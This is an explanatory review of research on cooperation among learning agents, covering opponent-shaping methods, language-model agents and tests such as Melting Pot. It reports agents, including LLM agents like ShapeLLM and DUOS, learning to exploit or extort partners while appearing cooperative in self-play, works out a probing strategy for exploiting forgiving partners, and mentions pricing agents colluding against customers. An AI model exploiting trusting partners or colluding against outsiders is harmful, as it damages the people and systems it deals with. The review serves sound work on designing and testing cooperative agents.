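In most of these experiments, agents have to play whoever they are given. Letting agents leave a partner who cheats them gives that partner another reason to cooperate. *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studied 20 Q-learners with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each round, either member of a pair could leave, and both then got new partners at random. Agents knew nothing about a new partner's past, but once they had played together, they could respond to the partner's last move.

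When Russell and colleagues paired agents at random every round, the agents quickly learned to defect. When agents could leave their partners, about 75% of rounds eventually ended in mutual cooperation. Most agents defected in their first round with a new partner, stayed anyway, and then either played tit-for-tat or always cooperated. In later rounds, many left partners who defected and stayed with those who cooperated.

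The hostile first round discourages cheating, because anyone who cheats and leaves has to go through it again with the next partner. Researchers call this round a hazing period.

One round of hazing isn't enough by itself to make cheating unprofitable. If an agent could always find a new partner that would cooperate from the second round, it could defect twice and leave, earning 1 and then 5, an average of 3 a round. An agent that stayed and cooperated for a whole 20-round episode would average only 2.9. But in the run that Russell and colleagues examined most closely, cooperators ended up paired with one another and defectors were left with each other, so a cheat would have had trouble finding another cooperator to exploit.

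When agents could also learn a separate policy for the second round, most defected in the first two rounds. This early defection makes it less attractive to cheat and leave, because the cheat now earns 1, 1 and 5, an average of 2.33 a round. Even so, cooperation fell to about 60%. Russell and colleagues think the extra policies made it harder for agents to learn which strategies did well in the long run.

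The learning was also slow. Agents took about five million episodes to reach 75% cooperation, and for much of the first 100,000 they were still learning when to leave. A designer could simulate that many episodes, but agents couldn't learn this way from scratch while dealing with people.

### Networks, reputations and names

A fixed network limits whom an agent can meet. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) placed 32 deep Q-learning agents on networks and had each play randomly chosen neighbours. Each agent saw its current partner's last move, which might have been against someone else. This gave the agents a simple form of reputation, which Russell and colleagues' agents lacked.

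Agents with more neighbours defected more. Son and colleagues explain that changing partners often has much the same effect as lowering the discount factor, because an agent is less likely to face the consequences of its last move. They generated 100 networks of each of three types. In the type that links every pair of agents with the same probability, most populations ended in complete mutual defection once that probability exceeded 20%.

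Agents also defected more when the average path between them was shorter. Son and colleagues found this in another type of network, where they kept the average number of neighbours at four but moved some of the links, which created shortcuts. Defection probably increased because agents that learned to defect could affect the rest of the population sooner.

Son and colleagues also let agents choose partners from the whole population. This supported mutual cooperation when agents saw only a candidate's recent moves. But when agents saw a candidate's identity and only its last move, mutual cooperation fell below 30% of interactions.

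They attribute this to cooperative agents having more to learn than defectors. A defector can pick one cooperative agent and learn to exploit it, but cooperative agents attract many partners and have to learn separately to retaliate against each defector that chooses them. Weis and colleagues also found that identifying partners undermined cooperation, but in their study the reason was that agents no longer needed to adapt. In both cases, an agent that knew its partner's identity could defect against some partners without changing how it treated the rest.

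When Son and colleagues showed agents a partner's last five or ten moves instead of one, mutual cooperation rose above 50% even with identities visible. Without identities, the longer record did not significantly change the final level of cooperation, but it slowed learning. Defectors could use the record to tell agents that always cooperate from those that retaliate, so they kept finding new agents to exploit until most of the cooperators had learned to retaliate.

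## Can an agent learn to account for its partner's learning?

In the previous experiments, cooperation depended on whom the agents met during training. Opponent shaping instead changes the learning rule, so that each update accounts for how a change in the agent's policy alters what its partner learns next, and how the partner's new policy then affects the agent's reward. An ordinary selfish update leaves this effect out. The agent still maximises only its own reward, but its update now includes the reward it gains by teaching its partner to cooperate.

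### Looking one step ahead

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea with a method called LOLA. Let V₁ be the agent's expected reward and V₂ the partner's. Both depend on the agent's policy θ₁ and the partner's policy θ₂. The symbols ∇₁ and ∇₂ stand for rates of change with respect to θ₁ and θ₂.

An ordinary learner follows ∇₁V₁, with θ₂ held fixed. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is about to take one ordinary learning step of size η:

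Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂

The agent then tries to increase its reward after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). If the step is small, this is roughly

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁.

The partner's step depends on θ₁, because what the partner learns depends on whom it plays. Taking this into account gives the direction in which LOLA changes the agent's policy:

∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The factor ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent's policy changes the direction of the partner's learning. The factor ∇₂V₁ measures how much the agent gains from each change in the partner's policy.

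The donation game with b = 1 and c = 0.5 shows what the extra term does. Suppose both players toss a coin for every move, so p = q = 0.5. The partner's gradient is −0.25 for both p and q. If the agent raises its p to 0.6, its degree of reciprocity rises from 0 to 0.1. The partner then has slightly less reason to defect, and its gradients become −0.22 for p and −0.18 for q.

After the partner's learning step, its p is therefore 0.03η higher than it would have been, and its q is 0.07η higher. The agent gains 0.5 for each unit increase in the partner's p or q, or 0.05η in total. Lowering its own q from 0.5 to 0.4 would bring the same benefit, since that also raises its reciprocity by 0.1.

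| Change to the agent's policy | Ordinary gradient | Added by LOLA | Total if η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise p (return cooperation) | −0.25 | +0.5η | +0.25 |
| Raise q (forgive defection) | −0.25 | −0.5η | −0.75 |

The ordinary gradient lowers p and q equally, so the agent doesn't become more reciprocal. LOLA adds an incentive to raise p and lower q, which moves the agent towards tit-for-tat (TFT). If η is below 0.5, p still falls at first, but more slowly than q, so reciprocity rises.

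### What LOLA achieved

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where each agent gets −1 a round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. The agents remembered one round and had a discount factor of 0.96.

Over 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. Most of the LOLA agents had learned something close to TFT. This was an important result in 2017 because nobody had programmed the agents to reciprocate. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from games they had played, LOLA pairs averaged −1.17.

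A selfish designer would also have chosen LOLA. The next table shows the agent's average reward under each combination of learning rules.

| Agent's learning rule | Partner is an ordinary learner | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An agent earns more with LOLA than with ordinary learning, whichever of the two its partner uses. Two LOLA agents also earn more than two ordinary learners, so the choice between these methods isn't a social dilemma.

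In Coins, ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. Those LOLA agents had access to their partner's network weights. When they had to estimate the partner's policy from its moves, the share fell to about 60%.

### Where the look-ahead fails

LOLA uses a table of second derivatives, with one entry for each pair of parameters, one from each player. The table has 25 entries for two policies with five probabilities each, and a trillion for two networks with a million weights each. Piche and colleagues say this growth makes LOLA impractical for language models. However, a program can avoid building the full table, since LOLA only needs its product with a single vector. Noise may be the more basic difficulty, because estimates of second derivatives from sampled games vary widely and make learning unstable.

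LOLA also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner. If the partner uses LOLA too, both agents mispredict each other's next step. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent acts as if it could shape the other without being shaped in return.

Two LOLA agents can do far worse than two ordinary learners in the game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Going straight against a driver who swerves earns 1 and costs the other driver 1, but a crash costs each of them 100. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), Lu, Willi and colleagues found that two LOLA agents averaged −85.96, while two ordinary learners averaged about zero. The drivers' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome except a crash, so the LOLA agents must have crashed in about 86% of rounds.

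*LOQA* (2024) reviews several proposed fixes. Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) combines LOLA with a variant that has stronger convergence guarantees. COLA looks for a pair of update rules in which each agent's assumption about the other is correct. POLA makes the update independent of how a policy is encoded as parameters. These methods still generally require knowledge of the partner's parameters, payoffs and learning rule.

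### Learning from many partner updates

Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, drops the assumed learning rule and treats training itself as a game. In each step of this larger game, the agent chooses a policy, both players play an entire ordinary game with their policies, and the partner then updates its policy. The agent tries to maximise its total reward over 100 such steps. Standard reinforcement learning can optimise this total directly, so M-FOS needs no second derivatives and isn't limited to the partner's next update.

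M-FOS averaged −0.51 against an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while the learner averaged −2.14. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then alternated between defection and an extortionate policy. The learner would have earned at least −2 by always defecting, but its updates were too small to keep up with these changes.

M-FOS also exploited LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. Foerster and colleagues had found no gain from a version of LOLA that anticipates a LOLA partner, but had warned that a broader search might find a way to exploit their method. Lu and colleagues found this exploit using a genetic algorithm, but a policy gradient version of M-FOS ended close to mutual cooperation with LOLA.

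When two M-FOS agents train together, the original problem returns at a higher level, because both are again independent selfish learners, now choosing policy updates instead of moves. Lu and colleagues warn that the outcome depends heavily on where this training starts, so they first trained each agent against ordinary learners and gradually replaced these with another M-FOS agent. Pairs trained this way averaged −1.01, which is almost full cooperation, and mostly played TFT.

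Best Response Shaping, a 2024 method, trains an agent against an approximate best response to the agent's own policy, as if the partner had already finished adapting rather than taken the single small step that LOLA assumes. In the donation game, such a partner would always cooperate with TFT, which earns TFT 0.5 a round, and would never cooperate with a pure defector, which would earn nothing.

But an agent can also profit by extorting a partner that always gives its best response. If the agent cooperated just over half the time after its partner cooperated, and never after its partner defected, it would earn about 0.75 and its partner almost nothing. Expecting a best response therefore gives an agent a reason to reciprocate, but not to share the gains equally.

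Meulemans and colleagues corrected an error in how earlier model-free methods assign credit. Learners usually update from a batch of games played in parallel. Suppose a partner uses batches of 100, and in one game the agent gives up 1 point to punish a defection. If the punishment changes the partner's next policy so that the agent earns 0.02 more points per game, the agent gains 2 points over the next 100 games, and the punishment was worthwhile. An algorithm that follows only the game with the punishment counts a loss of 1 point and a gain of 0.02.

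Meulemans and colleagues' method, COALA-PG, credits each move with the later rewards from all the parallel games. They prove that its estimates are unbiased, whereas M-FOS gives too much weight to the current game. COALA-PG also needs no access to the partner's policy or learning rule. The agent sees a history that spans several games, so it can observe how its partner changes.

How well the method works in practice is less certain. A reconstruction of it came last of nine entrants in Lee and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, but they had trained this version only to shape other learners. Weis and colleagues' mixed-pool training reaches a similar goal with an ordinary policy gradient.

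### How Advantage Alignment works

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced opponent shaping to a small change in the ordinary policy gradient. The change relies on advantages, which measure how much better a move turned out than the player's average in the same situation. A policy gradient makes a move more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

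The method assumes that the partner more often chooses moves that it expects to bring more reward. When the partner makes a move that is good for the agent, the agent can get the partner to repeat it in similar situations by helping the partner in later rounds, so that high reward follows the move. After a move that is bad for the agent, the agent should lower the partner's later reward instead.

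Let A₁(t) be the agent's advantage in round t and A₂(t) the partner's. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁(t) in the policy gradient with

A*(t) = A₁(t) + βδ · A₂(t) · [δA₁(t − 1) + δ²A₁(t − 2) + …].

The sum in brackets measures how well recent rounds went for the agent, with the latest rounds counting most. The added term pushes the agent to help its partner if those rounds went well for the agent and to hurt its partner if they went badly, and β sets the term's strength.

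For example, suppose β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, and the agent's advantage was 2 in the last round and 1 in the round before. The sum in brackets is 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 2.61. Cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for the partner, so the added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × 2.61 = 3.52. The total is −1 + 3.52 = 2.52, so the update makes cooperation more likely.

| Recent play for the agent | Agent's move | Own advantage | Added term | Total |
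|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (2.61) | Cooperate | −1 | +3.52 | +2.52 |
| Good (2.61) | Defect | +1 | −3.52 | −2.52 |
| Bad (−2.61) | Cooperate | −1 | −3.52 | −4.52 |
| Bad (−2.61) | Defect | +1 | +3.52 | +4.52 |

A selfish learner uses only the "own advantage" column, so it learns to defect in every case. With the added term, the agent learns to cooperate after good rounds and defect after bad ones, much as TFT does.

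The calculation only multiplies numbers, so it needs no second derivatives. Duque and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition on how policies are encoded, LOLA's correction is also built from products of the two players' advantages.

The added term multiplies two advantages, so doubling every payoff would quadruple it but only double the agent's own advantage. A designer therefore has to choose β separately for each game.

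Duque and colleagues also prove that the added term vanishes when both players are already in a Nash equilibrium. The method therefore won't push two reciprocating agents out of a cooperative equilibrium, but it also won't move two agents that always defect, because mutual defection is an equilibrium too.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, small networks trained this way learned a policy close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also tried a harder game, Commons Harvest, in which seven agents pick apples that regrow only if other apples remain nearby. They tested five copies of their agent alongside two that overharvest. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a baseline trained to exploit others scores 1, their agents scored 1.63 and no other method exceeded 0.94. They reported the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

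For larger groups, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version that adds up all the partners' advantages, each multiplied by the same sum of the agent's past advantages. After a bad round, the added term therefore favours hurting every partner, including those who cooperated. The agent could still learn to treat partners differently, but the formula doesn't identify who caused the loss.

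### Results with language models

Piche and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to Qwen 2.5 7B in the three text games where selfish self-play had made it greedy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the payoff for mutual cooperation is 3, the trained agents averaged 2.96 a round when playing copies of themselves. With β set to zero and everything else unchanged, they averaged 1.0, the payoff for mutual defection. Each figure comes from three runs.

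In the two splitting games, Piche and colleagues did eight training runs and paired the agents with cooperators and defectors. Their results let us calculate Lerer and Peysakhovich's three measures: SelfMatch (an agent's reward when paired with a copy of itself), Safety (its reward against a defector, compared with what it would get by defecting) and IncentC (how much its partner gains by cooperating).

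| Game | Agent | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split No-Comm | Cooperator | 127.5 | −14.2 | −14.2 |
| Split No-Comm | Defector | 82.5 | 0 | −14.2 |
| Split No-Comm | Advantage Alignment | 109.8 | −0.5 | 16.2 |
| Trust-and-Split | Cooperator | 49.9 | −10.0 | −0.7 |
| Trust-and-Split | Defector | 27.5 | 0 | −10.0 |
| Trust-and-Split | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | −1.3 | 7.1 |

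Only Advantage Alignment gives its partner a reason to cooperate, and it loses very little to defectors. This fits the earlier finding that a selfish learner learned to cooperate when trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent.

Piche and colleagues describe Advantage Alignment's result of 109.8 in Split No-Comm as about 86% of the best possible. But greedy agents already reach 65%, so Advantage Alignment achieved about 61% of the possible gain from cooperation. In Trust-and-Split, it achieved about 63%.

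Failed runs account for much of the shortfall. In each splitting game, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. If those two earned the greedy payoff, the other six averaged about 119 in Split No-Comm and 46 in Trust-and-Split, much closer to the maximum. In the failed runs, the probabilities the model assigned to its own text while playing no longer matched those the training program calculated. The updates then became unreliable, and the model often stopped following the required answer format.

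The agents also took more than an equal share from partners that always cooperated. In Split No-Comm, the agents earned 134 points and the cooperators 102.7, which were gains of 51.5 and 20.2 over greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the agents earned 44.9 and the cooperators 37.1. This division resembles mild extortion, although the cooperators still earned more than they would have under mutual defection.

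Advantage Alignment needs the partner's advantages during training, and therefore the partner's rewards. These are easy to get when a developer trains two copies of its own model. It would be much harder for an agent that kept learning while dealing with another company's agent, whose rewards it couldn't see. Once training ends, the agent acts only on what it observes in the game.

The method also needs careful tuning of β. Agents become greedy if β is too small, but if it is too large, the added term can outweigh the agent's own reward. Piche and colleagues found that agents then increased the term by doing badly themselves, since the product of two negative advantages is positive. The researchers used β values of 0.5, 1 and 2 in the three games.

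Training also depends on how the program estimates advantages. Piche and colleagues normally compare games that share the same random draws. Without this comparison, agents in Trust-and-Split earned 27.0, slightly less than greedy agents.

All the successful runs used Qwen 2.5 models. When Piche and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B on Trust-and-Split with the settings they had used for Qwen, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and the model produced malformed text. They hadn't tuned the settings for Olmo, so other settings might work.

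There is also little independent support. Several researchers who developed Advantage Alignment also worked on the language-model version. Lee and colleagues tried to include the original small-network method in their tournament but left it out because their implementation failed a check against the published results. Their implementation may have had an error, or the original result may be hard to reproduce.

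### Shaping can also serve exploitation

Opponent shaping does not require the agent to share the gains. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted model-free shaping to language models and used it for both exploitation and cooperation. In their method, ShapeLLM, a shaper and an ordinary learner play five games of 20 rounds. The learner updates after each game, while the shaper updates only after all five and maximises its total reward. The shaper's prompt includes a running count of every outcome so far, which lets it track how its partner changes.

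Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other and scored 1 each. When a shaper played an ordinary learner, the shaper scored 3.96 and the learner 0.10. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep its partner cooperating, and finally reduced it to almost nothing.

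By the end, the learner was cooperating with a partner that almost always defected. It could have earned more by defecting too, but it was probably no longer trying defection often enough to learn this. Garcia Segura and colleagues measured these payoffs after training, so the results don't show how long the exploitation would last if the learner kept updating.

To get cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, they had to change the shaper's goal. They raised its payoff for mutual cooperation above its payoff for exploiting a cooperator and left the learner's payoffs unchanged. The shaper then taught the learner to cooperate, and the learner earned 2.86. They also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, but at equilibrium the shaper would then cooperate while the learner defected.

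In a stag hunt, where neither player gains by exploiting the other, the shaper's goal did not have to change. Nine in ten pairs of ordinary learners settled on the worse equilibrium, and the average reward was 1.30. With a shaper, both players earned about 3.96.

Garcia Segura and colleagues always paired a shaper with an ordinary learner, which can't shape in return. The earlier paper *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that M-FOS agents usually learn to exploit ordinary learners when trained against them, but learn to reciprocate when trained with each other. A designer therefore can't assume that a shaping agent will cooperate with ordinary learners just because it cooperates with a copy of itself.

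*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) proposes an agent that shapes its partner's beliefs instead of the partner's policy. The agent simulates how its behaviour will change those beliefs over several steps, and its reward determines whether it encourages cooperation or confuses the partner. The method improved play in some controlled social dilemmas, but in more complex games with hidden roles it was sensitive to the quality of the agent's reward estimates.

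DUOS, the learned update rule that won Lee and colleagues' tournament, exploits ordinary learners but cooperates with a copy of itself. Once trained, it uses only its own payoffs and the moves it observes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it led an ordinary learner to cooperate in 92.9% of rounds while cooperating in only 16.4% itself. When it played a copy of itself, both players cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds.

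Lee and colleagues also tested whether DUOS's final policy alone was enough to produce this cooperation. They replayed the games with DUOS fixed to that policy from the start, and the ordinary learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The learner's cooperation therefore depended on how DUOS's policy changed over time.

The cooperation between copies has a simpler explanation. Self-play made up 40% of the initial training, and in those games Lee and colleagues gave each copy the average of both players' rewards, which creates the same incentives as joint-reward training. DUOS therefore learned to cooperate with its copy for a shared reward, while it learned to exploit ordinary learners for its own.

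## How should an agent meant to cooperate be tested?

DUOS cooperated with its copy but exploited ordinary learners, so a designer who tested it only in self-play would have missed the exploitation. The same problem arises with simpler agents. In Coins, pure cooperators did slightly better than amTFT agents when each type played its own copy, but they lost four times as much to a defector as amTFT agents did. When two copies cooperate throughout a game, neither has to respond to a defection, so their scores can't show how they would respond.

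A defector looks safe if the test doesn't count the gains it misses by not cooperating. Against amTFT, a defector earned only about half of what a cooperator would have.

### A minimal test

| Test | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar pure cooperators | The agent exploits partners who never retaliate, or punishes them for harmless moves |
| Pure defectors | The agent keeps cooperating with a partner that never does |
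| Several different conditional cooperators | The agent cooperates only with partners that share its own conventions |
| A forced defection during a game | One mistake ends cooperation for good |
| A new learner trained to exploit the agent | The agent has a weakness that its designer didn't think of |

The tester should record the partner's reward as well as the agent's. In Coins, the agent modelled on grim trigger got its high score against a pure cooperator by punishing it, even though it had done the agent no harm.

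The next table shows how simple strategies do on most of these tests, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each number is the agent's long-run average payoff per round. In the two "after a mistake" columns, the agent has defected once by accident. In the last column, the partner is a selfish learner with a discount factor of 0.9 that has found its best response to the agent.

| Agent | With its copy | With its copy, after a mistake | With TFT, after a mistake | With a pure defector | With a trained exploiter |
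|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure cooperator | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Pure defector | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| TFT | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Pavlov | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Generous TFT, g = 1/3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 | 2.17 |
| Generous TFT, g = 1/4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 3 |

Every strategy except the pure defector gets the same score in the first column, but the other columns show how they differ. Pavlov recovers from a mistake when it plays a copy of itself but not when it plays tit-for-tat (TFT), and a partner who discounts the future at all does best by defecting against Pavlov.

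The exploiter also exposes a flaw in generous TFT. The usual formula sets the forgiveness rate g at 1/3, the limit for a partner who doesn't discount the future. A partner who does discount it can gain by alternating between defection and cooperation. With discount factor δ, the partner earns 3 + 3δ over two rounds by cooperating steadily and 5 + 3gδ by alternating, so cooperation is at least as good only if g ≤ 1 − 2/(3δ). With δ = 0.9, the limit is about 0.26. Lowering g to 1/4 fixes the problem with almost no downside.

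Lerer and Peysakhovich suggested testing whether a finished agent can be exploited by training a new learner against it, since a fixed defector tries only one way of cheating. But a learner that finds no weakness may just be a poor learner. They tried this test in Pong and gave up because the training was unstable. Even in Coins, learning against a trained defector was slow, because the defector grabbed coins before the new learner could reach them.

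Partners can also change their behaviour during a game. Singh and colleagues tested how players adapt by replacing the partner's fixed strategy with another partway through. In their results table, language models adjusted in 3.7 rounds on average and people in 5.4, but elsewhere they write that the models adapted worse. The study had only ten human players. It also treated more cooperation after the switch as better, although cooperating more would be a mistake if the partner had switched to constant defection.

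### Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a suite that tests agents with unfamiliar partners. Developers can train their agents in a game for as long as they like, but not with the bots used in the test. In some scenarios a few bots join a group of trained agents, and in others one or a few trained agents join a group of bots. The score is the average reward of the trained agents.

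One of the games is an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma. Players walk around collecting "cooperate" and "defect" items. When two players interact, the mix of items each carries determines its move. Leibo and colleagues trained groups of eight learners, either selfishly or on joint rewards, and then placed them with bots. These are the scores for A3C, a standard policy gradient method.

| Partners | Selfish training | Joint-reward training |
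|---|---|---|
| The agents it trained with | 7.1 | 20.0 |
| Seven pure cooperators | 30.9 | 5.7 |
| Five trained agents and two defectors | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Seven reciprocators that tolerate one defection | 52.3 | 8.7 |
| Seven reciprocators that tolerate none | 32.9 | 9.1 |

In self-play, agents trained on joint reward score almost three times as high as selfishly trained agents, but the selfish agents score higher with every group of bots in the table. Selfish agents unsurprisingly did well with pure cooperators. Their success with reciprocators is harder to explain, because these bots respond to defection by defecting for the rest of the game.

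The likely reason is that a provoked bot defects on everyone, including the other bots, which then start defecting too. This punishment hurts the visitor no more than anyone else, and the visitor can profit before the defection spreads. The selfish agents earned less from the bots that tolerated no defection, which fits this explanation. Leibo and colleagues thought the best policy was probably to cooperate until near the end of the game, but the scores don't show whether any agent did so.

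The joint-reward agents earned much less with pure cooperators than with one another, although both kinds of partner cooperate. So the scores must also depend on something else, perhaps how often the players meet.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios and retrained the agents with improved methods. The ranking in the Prisoner's Dilemma changed, with joint-reward agents now doing best on average. Because both the scenarios and the agents had changed, the two results together don't show which kind of training prepares agents better for strangers.

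The new version also includes Coins, with partners similar to those in the minimal test. Some are pure cooperators or pure defectors. A harsh reciprocator defects for 100 steps after its partner takes a single coin of the wrong colour. A generous one defects for 150 steps, but only after its partner takes three such coins within 150 steps. Two others start punishing by going after the partner's coins even when this lowers their own reward.

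None of the trained agents learned to cooperate in Coins, but their scores looked good. Melting Pot sets the bottom of its scale at the score of an agent that moves randomly, and in Coins that agent scored so badly that every other agent seemed strong by comparison. Agapiou and colleagues discovered the problem by watching the agents play.

A top score against the generous reciprocator wouldn't prove that an agent cooperates. Agapiou and colleagues describe cooperation as the best reply to it, but under their rules an agent could take two wrong-coloured coins in every 150 steps without being punished. An agent that did this would outscore one that always cooperated.

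Melting Pot trains learners it calls exploiters against the bots to estimate the highest possible score, whereas the minimal test would train them against the agent itself. The choice of learner can matter a lot. In five rock-paper-scissors scenarios in Melting Pot, the usual exploiter did no better than random play, while one trained by another method did very well.

### What two contests found

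Twenty-three teams entered a contest based on Melting Pot, and the final round used 51 unseen scenarios. The winning team had written a policy by hand for specific games. Melting Pot allows this kind of preparation because the test introduces new partners but no new games.

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the results by estimating each entry's social abilities from its scores and from labels describing what each scenario required. The top entries were more likely to score well where no cooperative ability was needed, and some lower-scoring entries appeared to be better at cooperating. These estimates depend on the labels, which Tešić and colleagues say need improvement. Still, the finding is a good reason to report results for each kind of partner instead of a single average.

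The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, tested agents built on language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes its five settings. Agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages, and played social dilemmas on a reality show. The organisers changed the time, the place and the number of players between development and the final test, so contestants couldn't prepare for the exact situation.

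All 25 teams had to use the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, but each wrote the surrounding program that managed the agent's memory and its prompts to the model. The entries first played with the organisers' characters, and then the best entries played one another.

The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the lowest possible score in each scenario to the highest. Only five entries clearly beat the organisers' baseline, called the rational agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The lowest-scoring entries were typically weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

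Several teams reported much higher scores during development than in the final test, which suggests that they had tuned their agents to the practice scenarios. This is a reason to test agents with unfamiliar partners. The scores are weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable than Gemma 2.

No later Concordia contest seems to have taken place. A separate contest at NeurIPS 2026 covers bargaining, negotiation and persuasion. According to its call for participation, *GLEE Competition at IAB@NeurIPS 2026*, entrants' agents play live against people as well as other agents. Testing against people matters for any agent that will deal with the public, because people may not behave like any of the bots its designer included.

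### Should an agent exploit pure cooperators?

These tests can measure whether an agent exploits a pure cooperator, but the designer still has to decide whether it should. Melting Pot's scoring rewards this exploitation, and Agapiou and colleagues describe defection as the correct response to a pure cooperator in Coins.

One argument that an agent should exploit pure cooperators is that it works for its owner, and the partner has chosen not to defend itself. Another argument, from evolution, is that such an agent helps keep pure cooperators too rare for defectors to take over.

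Accepting a partner's generosity can also be harmless. In one scenario of Melting Pot's Clean Up game, bots spend much of their time cleaning a river so that apples will grow, and they rarely eat the apples themselves. The group does best if the visiting agents eat the apples and leave the cleaning to the bots.

In most social dilemmas, the victim loses much more than the exploiter gains. When an agent defects on a pure cooperator in Coins, the cooperator loses 124 points, about three times what the defector gains, and the imbalance is even greater in Trust-and-Split. The victims may also be people who trust the agent, or language models trained to be helpful.

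An agent also can't identify a pure cooperator without defecting on it. It could defect once, cooperate in the next round while it watches for retaliation, and then exploit any partner that didn't retaliate. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, steady cooperation earns a discounted total of 30. This strategy earns 48.2 against a pure cooperator, 29.3 against tit-for-tat and about 12.3 against grim trigger.

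Probing increases an agent's reward once about 4% of its partners are pure cooperators, if the rest play tit-for-tat (TFT). If the rest play grim trigger, about half must be pure cooperators. Training an agent only on its own reward is therefore likely to teach it to probe wherever partners forgive easily. To prevent this, a designer has to change the agent's reward, for example by subtracting some of the losses it causes others.

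### How much forgiveness is worth the risk?

A forgiving agent loses points against defectors but saves points after mistakes. This trade-off is easy to calculate for generous TFT, which forgives a defection with probability g. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, forgiving a constant defector loses it an average of g points a round. When two copies play each other, a mistake starts a run of retaliation that lasts 1/g rounds on average, during which each player averages half a point less per round than usual. If each player makes a mistake in a small fraction e of rounds, each loses about e/g points a round.

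Let d be the share of partners that always defect, and suppose the rest are copies of the agent. The average cost is then

d g + (1 − d) e/g,

which is lowest when g is the square root of (1 − d)e/d. With mistakes in 1% of rounds and 20% defectors, the best g is 0.2. With 10% defectors it rises to 0.3, but this is above the limit of 0.26 for partners with δ = 0.9, who would start to cheat. The designer must then accept slower recovery or tolerate some exploitation.

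An agent has the most reason to be lenient in complex environments, where it can easily mistake a clumsy or unusual move for cheating. A designer can make amTFT more lenient by raising its threshold for punishment.

The case for strictness is strongest when a company deploys many copies of the same agent, because anyone who learns how much the agent tolerates can take that much from every copy. The calculation assumes a fixed share of defectors, which is too optimistic in this case because leniency attracts cheating. Testing the agent against a trained exploiter estimates this risk better than testing it against a fixed set of partners.

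### When cooperation harms outsiders

Cooperation between AI agents can harm other people, as when pricing programs cooperate with one another at their customers' expense. The Concordia contest's organisers hope for wider benefits. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *Cooperative AI Contest*, says that cooperative AI can lead to technologies that "foster fairer and more flourishing societies".

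Failing to cooperate can hurt outsiders too. Piche and colleagues mention web crawlers that competed to download training data from small code-hosting sites and overloaded some of them. If the crawlers had limited their downloads, the sites would have stayed online. A high rate of cooperation doesn't guarantee that outsiders are safe, so a tester has to measure the effect on them separately.

Melting Pot's main score leaves this out. Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't measure how evenly the tested agents share their rewards. In one of their games, an agent can do well by occupying a room full of apples and keeping everyone else out.

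Leibo and colleagues proposed two further measures, the bots' average reward and how equally they share it. Joint-reward agents usually left the bots better off. In Chicken, these agents raised the bots' rewards a lot but made them slightly less equal, probably because not every bot found a cooperator to exploit. Both measures cover only the players, so they would miss harm to people outside the game, such as a customer who pays a higher price.

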